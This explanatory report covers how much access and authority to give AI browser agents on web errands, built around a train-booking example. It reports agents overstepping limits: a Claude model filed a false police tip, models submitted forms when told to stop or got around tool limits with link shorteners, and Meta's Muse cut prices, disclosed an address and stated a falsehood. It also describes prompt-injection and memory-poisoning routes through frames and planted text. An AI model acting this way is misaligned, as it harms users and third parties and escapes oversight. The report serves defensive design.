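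Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, signing in to sites, opening accounts, typing in personal data and making destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out forms in general. On a literal reading, the model may have followed all of these instructions, since it needed no account, bought nothing and gave no name. In a list like this, "destructive" more naturally suggests deleting or damaging something, though it could also describe a false lead in a murder case, which can waste detectives' time.

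The instruction to perform example tasks was ambiguous as well, because "example" suggests pretending and "perform" suggests really doing them. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic read the transcript as Claude producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis could change this view. That reading seems plausible, but it also means that the model treated a live police form as a place for sample content and had no rule against doing so.

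The police website's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the department calling the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the cases identified as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is true of the Philadelphia tip, mostly because the spam filter caught it. Officials did not explain why the filter did so, and a more detailed made-up tip might have got through.

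Adding "submit no forms" to the list would have prevented this tip, but an agent under a complete ban could hardly do anything. A search box is technically a form, and so are the date and price filters on a rail site. A narrower ban can fail too. In another evaluation that Search Engine Journal describes, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

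Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence". *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) quotes its definition: when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". For example, several models used link-shortening services to get around length limits on their tool for fetching web pages. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit this description because nothing was blocking the model, so a fix for persistence would not necessarily have prevented it.

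Anthropic responded by dropping some evaluations, moving others to offline versions and heavily restricting some of its web tools, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It also built software to detect and block the behaviours in the report. The offline versions are a sensible precaution for a laboratory, but they can't help a traveller whose agent has to buy a ticket on a live site.

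### The keyboard sale

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that it runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) adds that this machine has its own browser. Muse therefore works outside the user's own browser, but it can still act through accounts the user connects. Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that Meta advertised Muse as able to fill out forms for users and "negotiate on their behalf".

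Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Lautier writes in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* that the agent accepted CA$10 for a small Logitech keyboard listed at CA$15 without asking Robb. It gave the buyer Robb's home address and told them that meeting anywhere else was impossible.

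According to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, the buyer drove for half an hour and reached the building at around 9:15 pm. At 9:27 an automatic reply told him, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer eventually left and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened.

Robb complained publicly that he had not approved the deal or the disclosure. David Singleton, a Meta engineering executive, replied that investigations into similar reports had always found that Muse followed direct instructions and properly asked for permission.

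The logs partly supported Singleton's argument. SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* explains that Robb went through them with Meta's team and found that he had permitted automatic messages to Marketplace buyers during setup. Muse had offered him a one-time or a lasting permission, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The agent could then send messages based on a template, which included a pickup address that Robb had entered himself. Meta concluded that Muse had not breached his privacy settings. According to Robb, it also promised to explain more clearly what the permission covers.

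In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Robb says he had assumed the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

Meta has a case, since someone who puts a pickup address into a template for buyers presumably expects buyers to receive it. Haggling was also one of the product's advertised uses, and the agent would save a seller little work if the seller had to approve every message about a CA$15 keyboard. But Meta's finding concerns the privacy settings, and doesn't settle whether permission to send messages allowed the agent to cut the price by a third and agree to a pickup that evening. Nor does it justify the agent telling a stranger that Robb was at home, which it had no way of knowing.

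Meta's general policy did not clearly require Muse to ask Robb's permission for the deal itself either. Mint reports that Muse is supposed to request permission for sensitive actions, "like sending messages or making purchases". But Robb had already given standing permission for messages, and he was selling, not buying.

Muse made a different mistake with another of Robb's listings. It suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. Robb's limit was clear and the agent ignored it, so wording the instruction better would not have helped.

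### Two faults in the drafting

Anthropic's instructions in the Philadelphia test were a list of prohibitions, which left the model free to do anything the list didn't cover. The list covered the obvious dangers, such as purchases and new accounts, but nobody had anticipated a homicide page. Anthropic could add a rule about police forms, but the next random page might invite complaints about a doctor or objections to a neighbour's building plans.

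The alternative is to list what the agent may do and have it ask about everything else. This is safer when the author has forgotten something, because the agent asks instead of acting. But it also asks many more questions, and people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading them.

A workable default would depend on who a step affects. The agent could search, filter, compare and read without specific permission, as long as it stays on the permitted sites. It would need explicit permission before sending anything that a person or organisation will treat as genuine, or doing anything that it can't undo for free. This default would have let Haiku use a search box but not submit the tip form without permission. The model would still have to recognise that the police read their tips, but that is much easier than judging whether a false tip counts as "destructive".

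The Muse permission had a different fault. It named a type of action, sending messages, and the agent treated that as permission for whatever a message could bring about. A message can do very different things:

- It can answer a question, such as whether the keyboard works with a Mac.
- It can disclose something private, as the one with Robb's address did.
- It can make a deal. "CA$10 is fine, come tonight" is a commitment to a buyer who will then get into a car.
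- It can state a fact about the user that may be false, such as "Yep, I'm here!"

"Allow Always" controlled all of these with a single setting. Robb had approved a conversation that turned into a sale. Mint describes the problem as a disconnect between permission for a task and approval of the actions within it.

Software companies have a practical reason to base permissions on actions rather than consequences. A program can easily detect that an agent is about to send a message, but to tell whether the message accepts an offer, it has to interpret the text, which it may misinterpret. Permissions based on consequences match what users care about but are harder to enforce.

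Web pages raise the same difficulty, since a button labelled "Continue" may open the next page or complete a purchase. The traveller's request does too. "Using my saved card" permits a payment method, but an agent could take it as permission to pay for whatever the rail site puts in the basket, including €6 of travel insurance, as long as the total stays under €120.

### A mandate for the train

A mandate can avoid both faults by stating what the agent may do and describing each permission by its result. In the version below, the traveller lives in Brussels and the conference is in Frankfurt.

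| Field | What the traveller writes | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Book one adult, second class, one way from Brussels to Frankfurt on Thursday 14 January 2027, arriving by noon. The conference opens at 1 pm. | Which city, which day, and whether to include a return |
| Limits | Pay no more than €120 in total, including seat reservation and fees. Use only the rail company's own site and my saved card. | Whether €124 is close enough |
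| Data it may disclose | Give the rail company my name, my email address and, if the fare requires it, my date of birth. Leave optional fields blank. Say nothing about me that I haven't told you. | Whether to claim a student discount |
| Commitments it may make | Buy one ticket and accept the conditions that come with it. A non-refundable ticket is fine. Don't join or subscribe to anything, and don't add insurance. | Whether to join the loyalty scheme for a cheaper fare |
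| Stopping conditions | Stop and tell me if no train fits, if my calendar shows a different date, if a payment fails, or if the site requires something I haven't covered. Don't look for a way around it. | Whether to take the train the evening before |
| Expiry | This ends when the ticket confirmation arrives or at 8 pm today, whichever is earlier. It doesn't cover the return or any later trip. | Whether the agent may use the card again |

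The goal deliberately repeats some information. If the agent selects 7 January, the date contradicts the mandate even though the day is still a Thursday. The opening time explains the noon deadline, so an agent that finds only a train arriving at 12:20 can report it as a possibility instead of telling the traveller there are no trains.

Limits work best when they refer to something the agent can see on the page. The payment page shows a total, which the agent can compare with €120 after the site has added the seat reservation. "Stop before the final submission" is weaker, as Haiku's repeated submissions showed, because a model may not know which button is final. OpenAI's sample prompt that ends with "stop before submitting" has the same weakness. A traveller who wants to pay personally could write "stop at the page that shows the total price".

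The disclosure field protects privacy and also forbids the agent from making things up. An agent trying to stay under €120 has a reason to tick the student box, but the instruction to say nothing that the traveller hasn't supplied forbids this. The same instruction would have ruled out "Yep, I'm here!" and the invented sighting in Philadelphia. For a Marketplace sale, the seller could let the agent name the neighbourhood straight away but give the street address only after the seller has confirmed a time.

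Commitments need a separate field because a click can bind the traveller even when it discloses no new information. Another traveller might well make the opposite choice about non-refundable tickets. The choice is worth stating either way, because it determines how much a mistake with the date will cost.

The stopping conditions make an unfinished task an acceptable result. Without them, an agent that can't find a suitable train has only its goal to follow and is more likely to keep trying. A failed payment is one of the conditions because a site sometimes charges a card and then shows an error page, and an agent that tried again could buy two tickets. The evening train counts as unsuitable, so the agent reports it and the traveller can decide whether taking it is worth paying for a hotel room.

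An expiry keeps old permissions from accumulating. Robb's "Allow Always" applied to later buyers and later offers, whatever he had in mind when he clicked it. The 2025 Model Spec requires a timer or stopping point to address the same problem. For the train, the permission naturally ends when the confirmation arrives, or at 8 pm if it never does.

Even this mandate leaves things out. An agent that followed it exactly might stop at the cookie banner, because the site requires an answer that the traveller hasn't supplied. The model also may not follow a limit even when it is written down, as Muse's offer $100 below the minimum showed.

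### Who will write it

The obvious objection is that nobody will write such a long mandate for a train ticket, because people use agents to avoid this sort of work. The mandate is more than ten times as long as the original request, and a regular passenger could probably book the ticket in the time it takes to type it.

The keyboard sale supports the objection, though length wasn't the problem there. After the buyer had gone, Robb told Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me", in an exchange quoted in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Those nine words would have been a good mandate a day earlier. Robb tests technology for a living and still didn't think to write them until he had seen what could go wrong, and an ordinary seller is even less likely to think of them in advance.

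The agent could instead infer the mandate from the request. To some extent every agent already does this, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expect their models to fill in what a user leaves unsaid. Much of the train mandate is easy to infer, since the calendar contains the city, the date and the opening time, and hardly anyone who asks for a train ticket also wants a newsletter. An agent could fill in all six fields within seconds and show them to the traveller before it opens the rail site. Drafting them that early also prevents anything on the site from influencing what the agent is allowed to do.

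But an inferred mandate is based only on the user's words and habits, so it may repeat the misunderstanding it was supposed to prevent. A model that thinks "handle my listings" includes accepting offers will write that into the draft and then follow it. The user could correct the draft, but a screen full of sensible defaults is easy to approve without reading. The Philadelphia test was near the limit of inference, since the model chose its own errand and decided what performing it involved.

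Wrongly inferring a permission is also worse than wrongly inferring a limit. If the agent infers a limit the traveller didn't want, such as refusing all non-refundable tickets, the traveller has to answer an extra question. If it infers a permission the traveller didn't want to give, the result may be a wasted €118 or a stranger at the door. An agent should therefore infer restrictions more readily than permissions. It can assume that the traveller doesn't want insurance, but not that they would accept a hotel night, however cheap the evening train is.

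Providers can draft much of an instruction for their users. Robb was selling through an agent for the first time, but a provider can learn from many sales. Lautier reports that people downloaded Muse more than 2.5 million times in its first three weeks. A company with that many users will soon learn that second-hand sales involve a lowest price, a pickup place and a time when somebody is home, and it can ask every seller for these before the agent sends the first message. The provider can also make refusing optional cookies the default for everyone, so users don't have to give instructions about cookie banners.

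The user then has to decide only the few points that the agent can't settle from the calendar or with a sensible default. For the train, the agent probably needs to ask only whether the €120 also has to cover the journey home and whether the traveller would accept a non-refundable ticket.

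## Which sites and data should the agent be able to reach?

The mandate for the train permits one site and one card, but it is only text that the model reads. The surrounding software determines what the agent can open, see and press. The access it grants can cover the whole browser, one site, reading or writing on that site, one type of command, or a single item such as one day of a calendar.

### The whole browser, or one site at a time

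Chrome has a setting that lets an outside AI agent connect to a browser that is already running. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that such an agent can access all data in the browser profile, including open tabs, cookies and data stored by sites. A profile is the logins, history and settings that Chrome keeps for one user. Google offers the setting to programmers who want a coding agent to investigate a problem on a page they already have open, without having to recreate it. This access is far too broad for an agent buying a train ticket. Limiting an agent to the browser may keep it out of other programs on the computer, but it doesn't protect any of the user's online accounts from the agent.

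Employers can limit this a little. Google Cloud says that in Chrome's business version, an AI agent can't export data that the employee using it isn't authorised to export. These inherited limits don't protect consumers, who are entitled to read their own email and withdraw all their own money.

Users of Claude in Chrome already manage permissions by site. They can review which sites they have set to "always allow", revoke any of them and look through the history of permissions. If a traveller approves only the rail site, the agent has no permission to open the bank's site, so a planted instruction to open it should fail.

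Approving a whole site still gives the agent broad access. The traveller's rail account contains old journeys, a home address and a button that cancels next month's trip to Paris. Approving two sites also means the agent could move data between them, since it can read on one and type on the other.

Private facts can leak without any text passing between sites. *AgentTell* (2026), a benchmark of 20 scenarios and 100 tasks, measures what a site can infer about the user's data elsewhere from the choices an agent makes. Nobody plants an instruction or asks for the private data, and the same-origin policy, the browser's barrier between sites, still holds. For example, an agent might pick a train seat next to the toilet because it has read an email from a clinic. The rail company never sees the email, but it could guess something about the traveller's health. A list of approved sites can't prevent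 this if both sites are on it, so the surest protection is for the agent never to read the email.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined how seven agentic browsers treat the same-origin policy. In late January and early February 2026, they set up test pages on two domains and gave each agent tasks by hand to check whether it could read frames (windows within a page that show content from elsewhere), other tabs, hidden text and password fields, and whether it could type.

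ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read frames from a different origin and could enter text into pages. Together, these abilities make a leak possible. A malicious advert inside a webmail page could contain instructions to copy part of an email into a form the advertiser controls. If the agent follows them, the email reaches the advertiser even though the browser's barrier between the two sites never failed. The researchers say the policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

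The remaining three lacked at least one of those abilities. Copilot in Microsoft's Edge freely read tabs from different sites, but it couldn't fill in a form, so it had no obvious way to pass on what it had read. Firefox's AI mode received only the main text of a page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. It couldn't have booked the train. The University of Washington summary calls Firefox's mode the least risky and the most limited of those tested, and finds that browsers giving their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

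Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the theft only on Atlas, which OpenAI has since shut down. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused the simple instructions the researchers planted, but the researchers did not set out to write cleverer ones. OpenAI declined their report because it contained no complete prompt-injection attack. The researchers still thought the risk serious enough to recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. All these products have changed since February. The reason the three limited browsers did well is less likely to become outdated, because an attacker can't make an agent type into a page if it lacks that ability.

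One response is to apply the same-origin policy to agents. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this its main recommendation to developers, after the security company demonstrated data theft and confused sessions in unnamed products. Wang and colleagues have built a version called SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. In their tests, it enforced the policy effectively, kept the agent useful and slowed it only slightly.

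However, a rule that blocked every transfer between origins would also block the train booking. Google instead decides for each task which sites may take part.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Parker describes this design, called Agent Origin Sets, in a December 2025 post. Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session. Gemini may read content from the read-only origins, and may also click and type on the read-writable ones. In the train example, the calendar would be read-only and the rail site read-writable.

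The main Gemini model, which plans each step, proposes which origins to access, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. The planner reads web pages, so it is exposed to anything an attacker has written on them, while the gating function receives no untrusted web content. A sentence hidden in a hotel review might lead the planner to propose an attacker's site, but it can't reach the gating function directly. The planner can also use pages the user has explicitly shared, but it still can't add new origins by itself.

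The lists limit which data the agent receives and where it can send data. Calendar data can go only to a writable origin, in this case the rail company. A compromised agent could still type the wrong appointment into the rail company's form, but it couldn't post the appointment on a stranger's website. Chrome can also withhold content that comes from outside the readable set, so the model never receives it.

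The same rule applies to frames. If the rail site shows an advert from an origin that isn't on the list, the traveller can still see the advert, but it is left out of the model's input. In the webmail example, the planted text would never reach the agent.

New addresses need more work, because an agent can't know at the start every page it will visit:

- If the planner wants to open a new origin, a variant of Chrome's reviewer model checks its relevance before Chrome adds it to the readable set and loads the page.
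- If a page moves to a new origin by itself, for example from the rail site to a payment company, the same reviewer checks the move.
- If the model writes an address itself, a deterministic check allows only known, public ones. An address can carry data: a model could open an attacker's site with the traveller's email address tacked on to the end of the link, and the attacker would need only to read the server's log.

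Google also divides the agent's other tools, such as those that fetch data without opening a page, into read tools and write tools, and checks that each call suits the task.

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker says Google wanted to see how real tasks ran into the limits before tuning them, and gives no date for the full design. The simpler version may be why the Washington tests, about two months later, still found Gemini reading frames from other origins, though the study did not establish the cause.

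Separate lists for reading and writing would prevent a good deal of harm. An agent with only read permission can't delete a calendar entry, even if it is misled. But the design depends on the gating function judging sensibly what is relevant, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google has not explained how the function does this or how well it withstands malicious input. Google does treat the lists as a security boundary, and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of such boundaries.

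The lists don't restrict what the agent can do within a writable origin. Once the rail site is writable, the agent may press any button on it, including the one that cancels the trip to Paris.

### One permission for every click

A proposal from Google engineers would add limits on the types of command a program can send through WebDriver BiDi, which W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* defines as a protocol for inspecting and remotely controlling browsers. Developers mostly use it to test websites automatically. A program sends commands such as "open this address", and the browser can send back events, for instance that a page has finished loading. Coluna da Manhã's *Google busca limitar el uso de IA en Chrome por posibles riesgos* explains that the protocol currently assumes complete trust between browser and program. That assumption is reasonable when developers test their own shops, but much less so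 when an AI model reads strangers' pages.

The engineers want to add a restricted type of session for agents. An agent would start with no permissions and request the ones it needs, which the user or the browser would grant or refuse. An access list would state which pages the agent may visit, which commands it may issue and which events it may receive, either everywhere or in one tab. The user could pause the agent, withdraw a permission or end the session at any time. Infobae adds that Chrome might mark the tabs under an agent's control.

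TecnoAndroid gives two examples of limits on an agent's access. A user could let an agent read a site but not click or type there. Or the agent could move freely around a shop but be blocked from going to an outside payment site, even if it were convinced that it had permission to continue.

That second example would suit the train purchase well. If the rail company sends customers to a separate payment site, a browser that blocks that site stops the purchase without anybody having to recognise the final button. If it takes payment on its own pages, blocking a separate payment site won't stop the purchase.

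The proposal's main weakness is that it treats all clicks alike. As Infobae notes, a browser that lets an agent click on a page might not distinguish a button that moves to the next step from one that deletes information. On the rail site, "Next", "Add insurance" and "Cancel booking" would all need the same permission, which is the fault that Muse's "Allow Always" had. The alternative is to forbid clicking, but then the agent could only read pages.

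The plan is also at a very early stage. Google's engineers announced it as an "intent to prototype", which Google's *What are Blink Intents?* describes as the first checkpoint for a new feature in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They have not set a release date or decided how users would see the requests or how finely the permissions could be divided. W3C's *Web Platform Incubator Community Group* page lists a repository called "agentic-webdriver-bidi", presumably for this work. Other browsers could adopt the result if it became part of the standard.

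Even then, it would restrict only agents that connect through WebDriver BiDi. Many agents instead use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a lower-level way to control Chrome, and an agent built into a browser may need neither.

Websites could name the actions they offer, which would give users a better unit of permission than the click. WebMCP, a proposed standard that Chrome began testing in 2026, lets a page register a tool with a name, a description and the details it requires. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, Shopify now provides ten such tools on every storefront that uses its standard Liquid templates, and ChatGPT's desktop browser can use them for eligible users. Shopify's "proceed_to_checkout" tool takes the shopper to the checkout with the current basket but doesn't complete the purchase. A user could sensibly allow that tool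 but refuse one that makes the payment.

This works only as far as the site's operator names its tools honestly and completely. The browser also has to restrict ordinary clicking, because ChatGPT may click instead when a page offers no suitable tool.

### One day of a calendar

The narrowest permissions cover a single item, such as one calendar day, one flight or one card. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system that grants access at this level. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find room in the calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting an existing event. Limiting which sites the agent can reach wouldn't prevent this, since the agent needs the calendar. Allowing it to read the calendar and create events, but not to change or delete existing ones, would prevent the deletion.

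A permission in AC4A consists of a resource and an action, usually read, write or create. The application arranges its resources as a tree. For example, a year contains months, and each month contains days. Permission for a branch covers everything below it.

Before each access, AC4A determines which resources the agent needs for that action and subtracts, one by one, those the user has already granted for the same action. If nothing remains, it allows the access. For example, if an agent tries to read data for January and February but has permission only for January, February remains, so AC4A blocks the request and shows the user what was missing.

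For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources. It might link the calendar grid to the month on display, and the "Save" button to write access for the chosen date. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over each part the agent has no permission for.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent began with no permissions, so the whole calendar was blocked. When the user granted read access to June 2026, that month appeared, but July stayed hidden. The controls for adding an event on 29 June also stayed hidden, because the user had allowed only reading.

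On Expedia, AC4A let an agent with permission to read flights see the search results but not a pop-up for hiring a car. The agent could not book a flight until the user allowed it to book one specific flight, DL 1847. AC4A then blocked the card details in the wallet until the user allowed the agent to read them. The same permissions worked whether the agent used the web pages or called the services directly.

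In these demonstrations, AC4A blocked every overreach the researchers deliberately triggered and let the agent continue once they granted the missing permission. Sharma and Grossman did not measure success rates or compare AC4A with other systems, so the demonstrations show that resource permissions can work on real sites but give little evidence of how reliably. Booking one flight also took four separate grants. AC4A can draft permissions from a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July", or infer them from the task. In its most permissive mode, YOLO, it grants permissions without asking anyone, which the researchers acknowledge isn't secure.

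Sharma and Grossman consider the configuration files the biggest practical limitation. They wrote one for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a page redesign can break it. Parts of a page that the file doesn't mention stay visible, so the agent could see a new panel of private data until somebody updated the file. Covering the page with boxes may also fail to stop an agent that reads the underlying code, since Atlas and Claude both read hidden elements in the Washington tests.

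AC4A has two other gaps that matter for the train. It can't yet express a condition such as "check out if the total is below $200", so it wouldn't stop a €124 purchase. Its permissions also last until somebody removes them, so if a user lets the agent move one appointment on a given day, then next week the agent could still delete another appointment scheduled for that day.

### Passwords, cards and memory

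An agent rarely needs to know a password. Chrome hides passwords from Gemini and asks the user before signing in. But when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested other products, Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could both read a password that the page displayed only as dots. Users can avoid this by signing in themselves before starting the agent.

Google is also looking for ways to let agents sign in without handling passwords. Goto (2026), in *Intent to Experiment*, proposes browser functions that would let an agent sign its user in through a federated account, which is an account with one company that also works on other companies' sites. But one such account may give access to dozens of sites, so the list of permitted sites would matter even more.

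Hiding the password from the agent keeps an attacker from stealing it and using it later. It doesn't limit what the agent can do after signing in, because the session stays logged in without the password.

Saved cards work similarly. If the rail company stores the card, the agent can pay by choosing "card ending in 4417" and never sees the full number, so a malicious page can't trick it into typing the number elsewhere. This is safer than letting the agent read the card from a wallet, as in the AC4A demonstration, but it doesn't prevent overspending. The most dependable way to enforce the traveller's cap is a virtual card with a spending limit, which some banks issue. With a €120 limit, the bank would decline the €124 ticket even if the agent had forgotten the cap.

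Access to browsing history is easier to decide, because the history can reveal an illness, a job search or a divorce, and the agent doesn't need it to book the train.

Memory is harder to restrict because it's useful. An agent that remembers its user prefers window seats doesn't have to ask again. But memory also carries information from one site to another over weeks, long after any list of allowed origins for the first task has expired. Near the end of the Washington experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked. It named seven, gathered from past conversations and pages.

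False information can travel in the same way, even without a planted instruction. The University of Washington researchers imagine a user who visits a fake bank site with a false phone number. The agent might recognise the fraud at the time, but when the user later asks for the bank's number, it may remember the number and not where it came from. Planted instructions can last too. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab summarises a study of AI agents in which attacks that planted text in memory files succeeded in both current and future sessions.

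The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reported in January that Google planned to let Gemini in Chrome keep context from past conversations. A cautious rule would let the agent remember what the user has told it, such as a preference for window seats, and forget what it has read on websites. The agent would then have to look up information such as the bank's phone number each time, which is a minor inconvenience.

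Whatever the agent reads may also reach its provider. Jacobs reports in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that Chrome streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers, and that Google may keep page content in the user's account activity, depending on the privacy settings. Restricting what the agent can read therefore limits what its provider may receive, as well as helping protect the user from dishonest websites.

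### The user's browser, a separate profile or a remote one

The choice of browser profile settles many of these questions at once. An agent working in the user's everyday profile starts with every login the user has accumulated, so each limit has to remove access it already has. A new profile starts with no logins, and the traveller signs in only to the rail site. Keeping the agent out of the mailbox then doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on a list of approved sites. This requires an extra login, and the user has to avoid gradually signing in to everything in the new profile, which would give the agent the same access as the everyday one.

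A remote browser goes further by moving the session off the user's computer. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) describes such a service for developers. The agent uses a copy of Chrome in Cloudflare's network while a person can watch it live. At a login page, the agent can hand control to the person, who signs in and hands it back. However, the new rail session is then on another company's machine, and Cloudflare also offers recordings of everything that happens on the page. The recordings help explain why the agent bought the wrong ticket, but they may also contain the traveller's name, address and date of birth, so the user should find out who keeps them and for how long.

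When the agent makes a purchase from one account, a separate browser profile on the user's own computer protects the other accounts about as well as a remote browser does, and it involves one fewer company.

### What the train needs

The traveller could combine the units as follows.

| Unit | Access for the train | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | A separate profile, signed in to the rail site | The agent can use everything in the rail account |
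| Site | The rail site and its payment page, until the ticket arrives | It cancels the trip to Paris |
| Reading and writing | Read the calendar; read and write on the rail site | It reads a month of other appointments, and its choices hint at one of them |
| Type of command | Open pages, click and type; no uploads or downloads | It clicks "Add insurance" |
| Single resource | Read 14 January 2027 in the calendar; create one booking for that day | The ticket costs €124 |

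Most consumers can set up only the first two rows themselves today. Chrome makes part of the third row's decision for its own agent, and the last two rows depend on a prototype and a research system.

The simplest way to protect the traveller's calendar is to give the agent no access to it. A calendar login in the new profile would expose far more than one date, and the mandate already gives the conference date as 14 January. Without access, though, the agent can't notice if the traveller has written down the wrong Thursday. With permission to read only 14 January, it could stop if it found that day empty, but it couldn't look at the 21st to find the right date. Until products offer that kind of permission, the traveller can check the date in the calendar and paste the conference entry into the request.

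## Which actions should need approval, and which should be ruled out?

Permission to click covers "Search", "Buy now" and "Cancel booking" alike, so the job description has to sort actions by what they do.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, going to the checkout and paying, and OpenAI required a safeguard for paying. It barred Operator from buying or selling shares.

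Reversibility is the most useful property to consider first, because an action that the user can undo in a minute rarely needs approval in advance. Whether an action is reversible often depends more on the site's terms than on the button the agent clicks. The same "Buy now" button might sell a fully refundable fare or a nonrefundable one, so the agent has to read the refund conditions before it can classify the purchase. Reversibility can also change later, since a deleted email can be recovered only until someone empties the trash.

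The page usually shows what an action costs, but not always the full amount. For example, a free trial might cost nothing today but €15 a month from February.

Nobody can reverse a disclosure of personal data, and a page's scripts can read a field as soon as the agent fills it in. An agent that asks for approval only before pressing "Submit" may therefore be asking too late.

Some actions mainly affect other people. A message, a public review or a restaurant booking costs the user nothing, but someone else may act on it, as the man did when he drove to Matt Robb's building for a keyboard.

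Together, these properties suggest four tiers:

- The agent can act freely if the step is easy to undo, costs nothing, reveals nothing beyond what the mandate allows and doesn't affect anyone else. Searching, filtering fares and filling a basket belong here.
- It should ask for confirmation if the step has real consequences that the user can judge from a short description. Examples are buying a ticket, cancelling a trip, sending a message or giving a new site a home address.
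- It should hand over steps that depend on the user's secrets, identity or personal consent, such as typing a password or proving who they are. In the EU, a traveller who presses the payment button in person also avoids the unsettled question of whether an agent's click counts as the consumer's acknowledgement.
- It should refuse if the worst outcome is so bad that a prompt is too weak a safeguard. Moving savings to a new payee and permanently deleting a mailbox are good candidates.

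Some steps are riskier than they look. Changing an account's recovery email address belongs in the last tier because whoever owns the new address may be able to take over the account, even though the change is free, takes seconds and seems easy to reverse.

### What the products allow

The three large providers draw these lines in different places. Chrome's rules come from Google's help page for auto browse, and Claude's come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

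Atlas, ChatGPT's browser, has closed, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* confirms that Operator's successor is no longer available either. The nearest equivalent for a delegated errand is now the cloud browser, described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* gives a fuller list of sensitive actions and applies the same confirmation requirements to other browser tasks.

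The Claude column below assumes "Automatically approve", the default mode in the newer version of its side panel.

| Action | Chrome auto browse | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a task | Shows a plan and waits for the user to start it | Starts without waiting for approval of each step | Starts, then asks about sites |
| Opening a new site | Chooses sites itself; asks before those with highly sensitive financial or health data | Goes ahead after an automatic check; asks before financial sites | Asks, unless the user has changed the setting |
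| Searching, reading, filling a basket | Runs freely | Runs freely after an automatic check | Runs freely on an approved site |
| Signing in | Asks, then Google Password Manager signs in | Uses existing logins, or 1Password fills them in | Hands over: the user fills in a secure form |
| Entering personal data | Aims to ask before submitting a form | Asks before entering potentially sensitive data; may not handle sensitive card or ID data | Asks just before sending sensitive data |
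| Sending a message | Aims to ask | No fixed rule; the automatic check decides | Asks |
| Completing a purchase | May hand over the final step | Prohibited | Asks, then can pay |
| Creating an account | May hand over | Prohibited | Asks before account commitments |
| Deleting something | Aims to ask before changing the user's data | Permanent deletion prohibited | Asks |
| Refused or blocked | Tasks that may break Google's policy on prohibited uses | Adult and pirated-content sites; trading; bypassing captchas | Sites the user has blocked; some restricted actions |

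The three products differ most on purchases. If a traveller asked each of them to buy the same train ticket, ChatGPT would probably ask for approval before paying. Chrome would go as far as the payment page and ask the traveller to finish or confirm. Claude could find the train but would have to leave the purchase to the traveller. Google's handover and Anthropic's ban are similar in practice, because the traveller makes the last click in both cases. ChatGPT can pay after the traveller approves from a phone, although OpenAI warns that some sites and transaction steps won't work.

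Anthropic is the most permissive of the three about messages. Claude always needs the user's permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information, but it doesn't always need permission to send an email or cancel a booking. Anthropic advises users to stay close when Claude sends messages in their name, or to switch to manual approval, but leaves the decision to them. If Claude misread the errand and pressed "Cancel booking" on the Paris trip, only its automatic check could prevent the cancellation.

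The three differ in what one approval covers, though none needs to show the model a password. Google lets users keep a list of sites where Gemini may sign in automatically. With ChatGPT, the user types the password, and OpenAI then keeps the session for future tasks until it expires. Either way, letting the agent sign in once can give it standing permission to use the account. A traveller who wants access to end once the ticket is booked has to remove the site from Google's list and sign out, or clear the site's data from ChatGPT's cloud browser.

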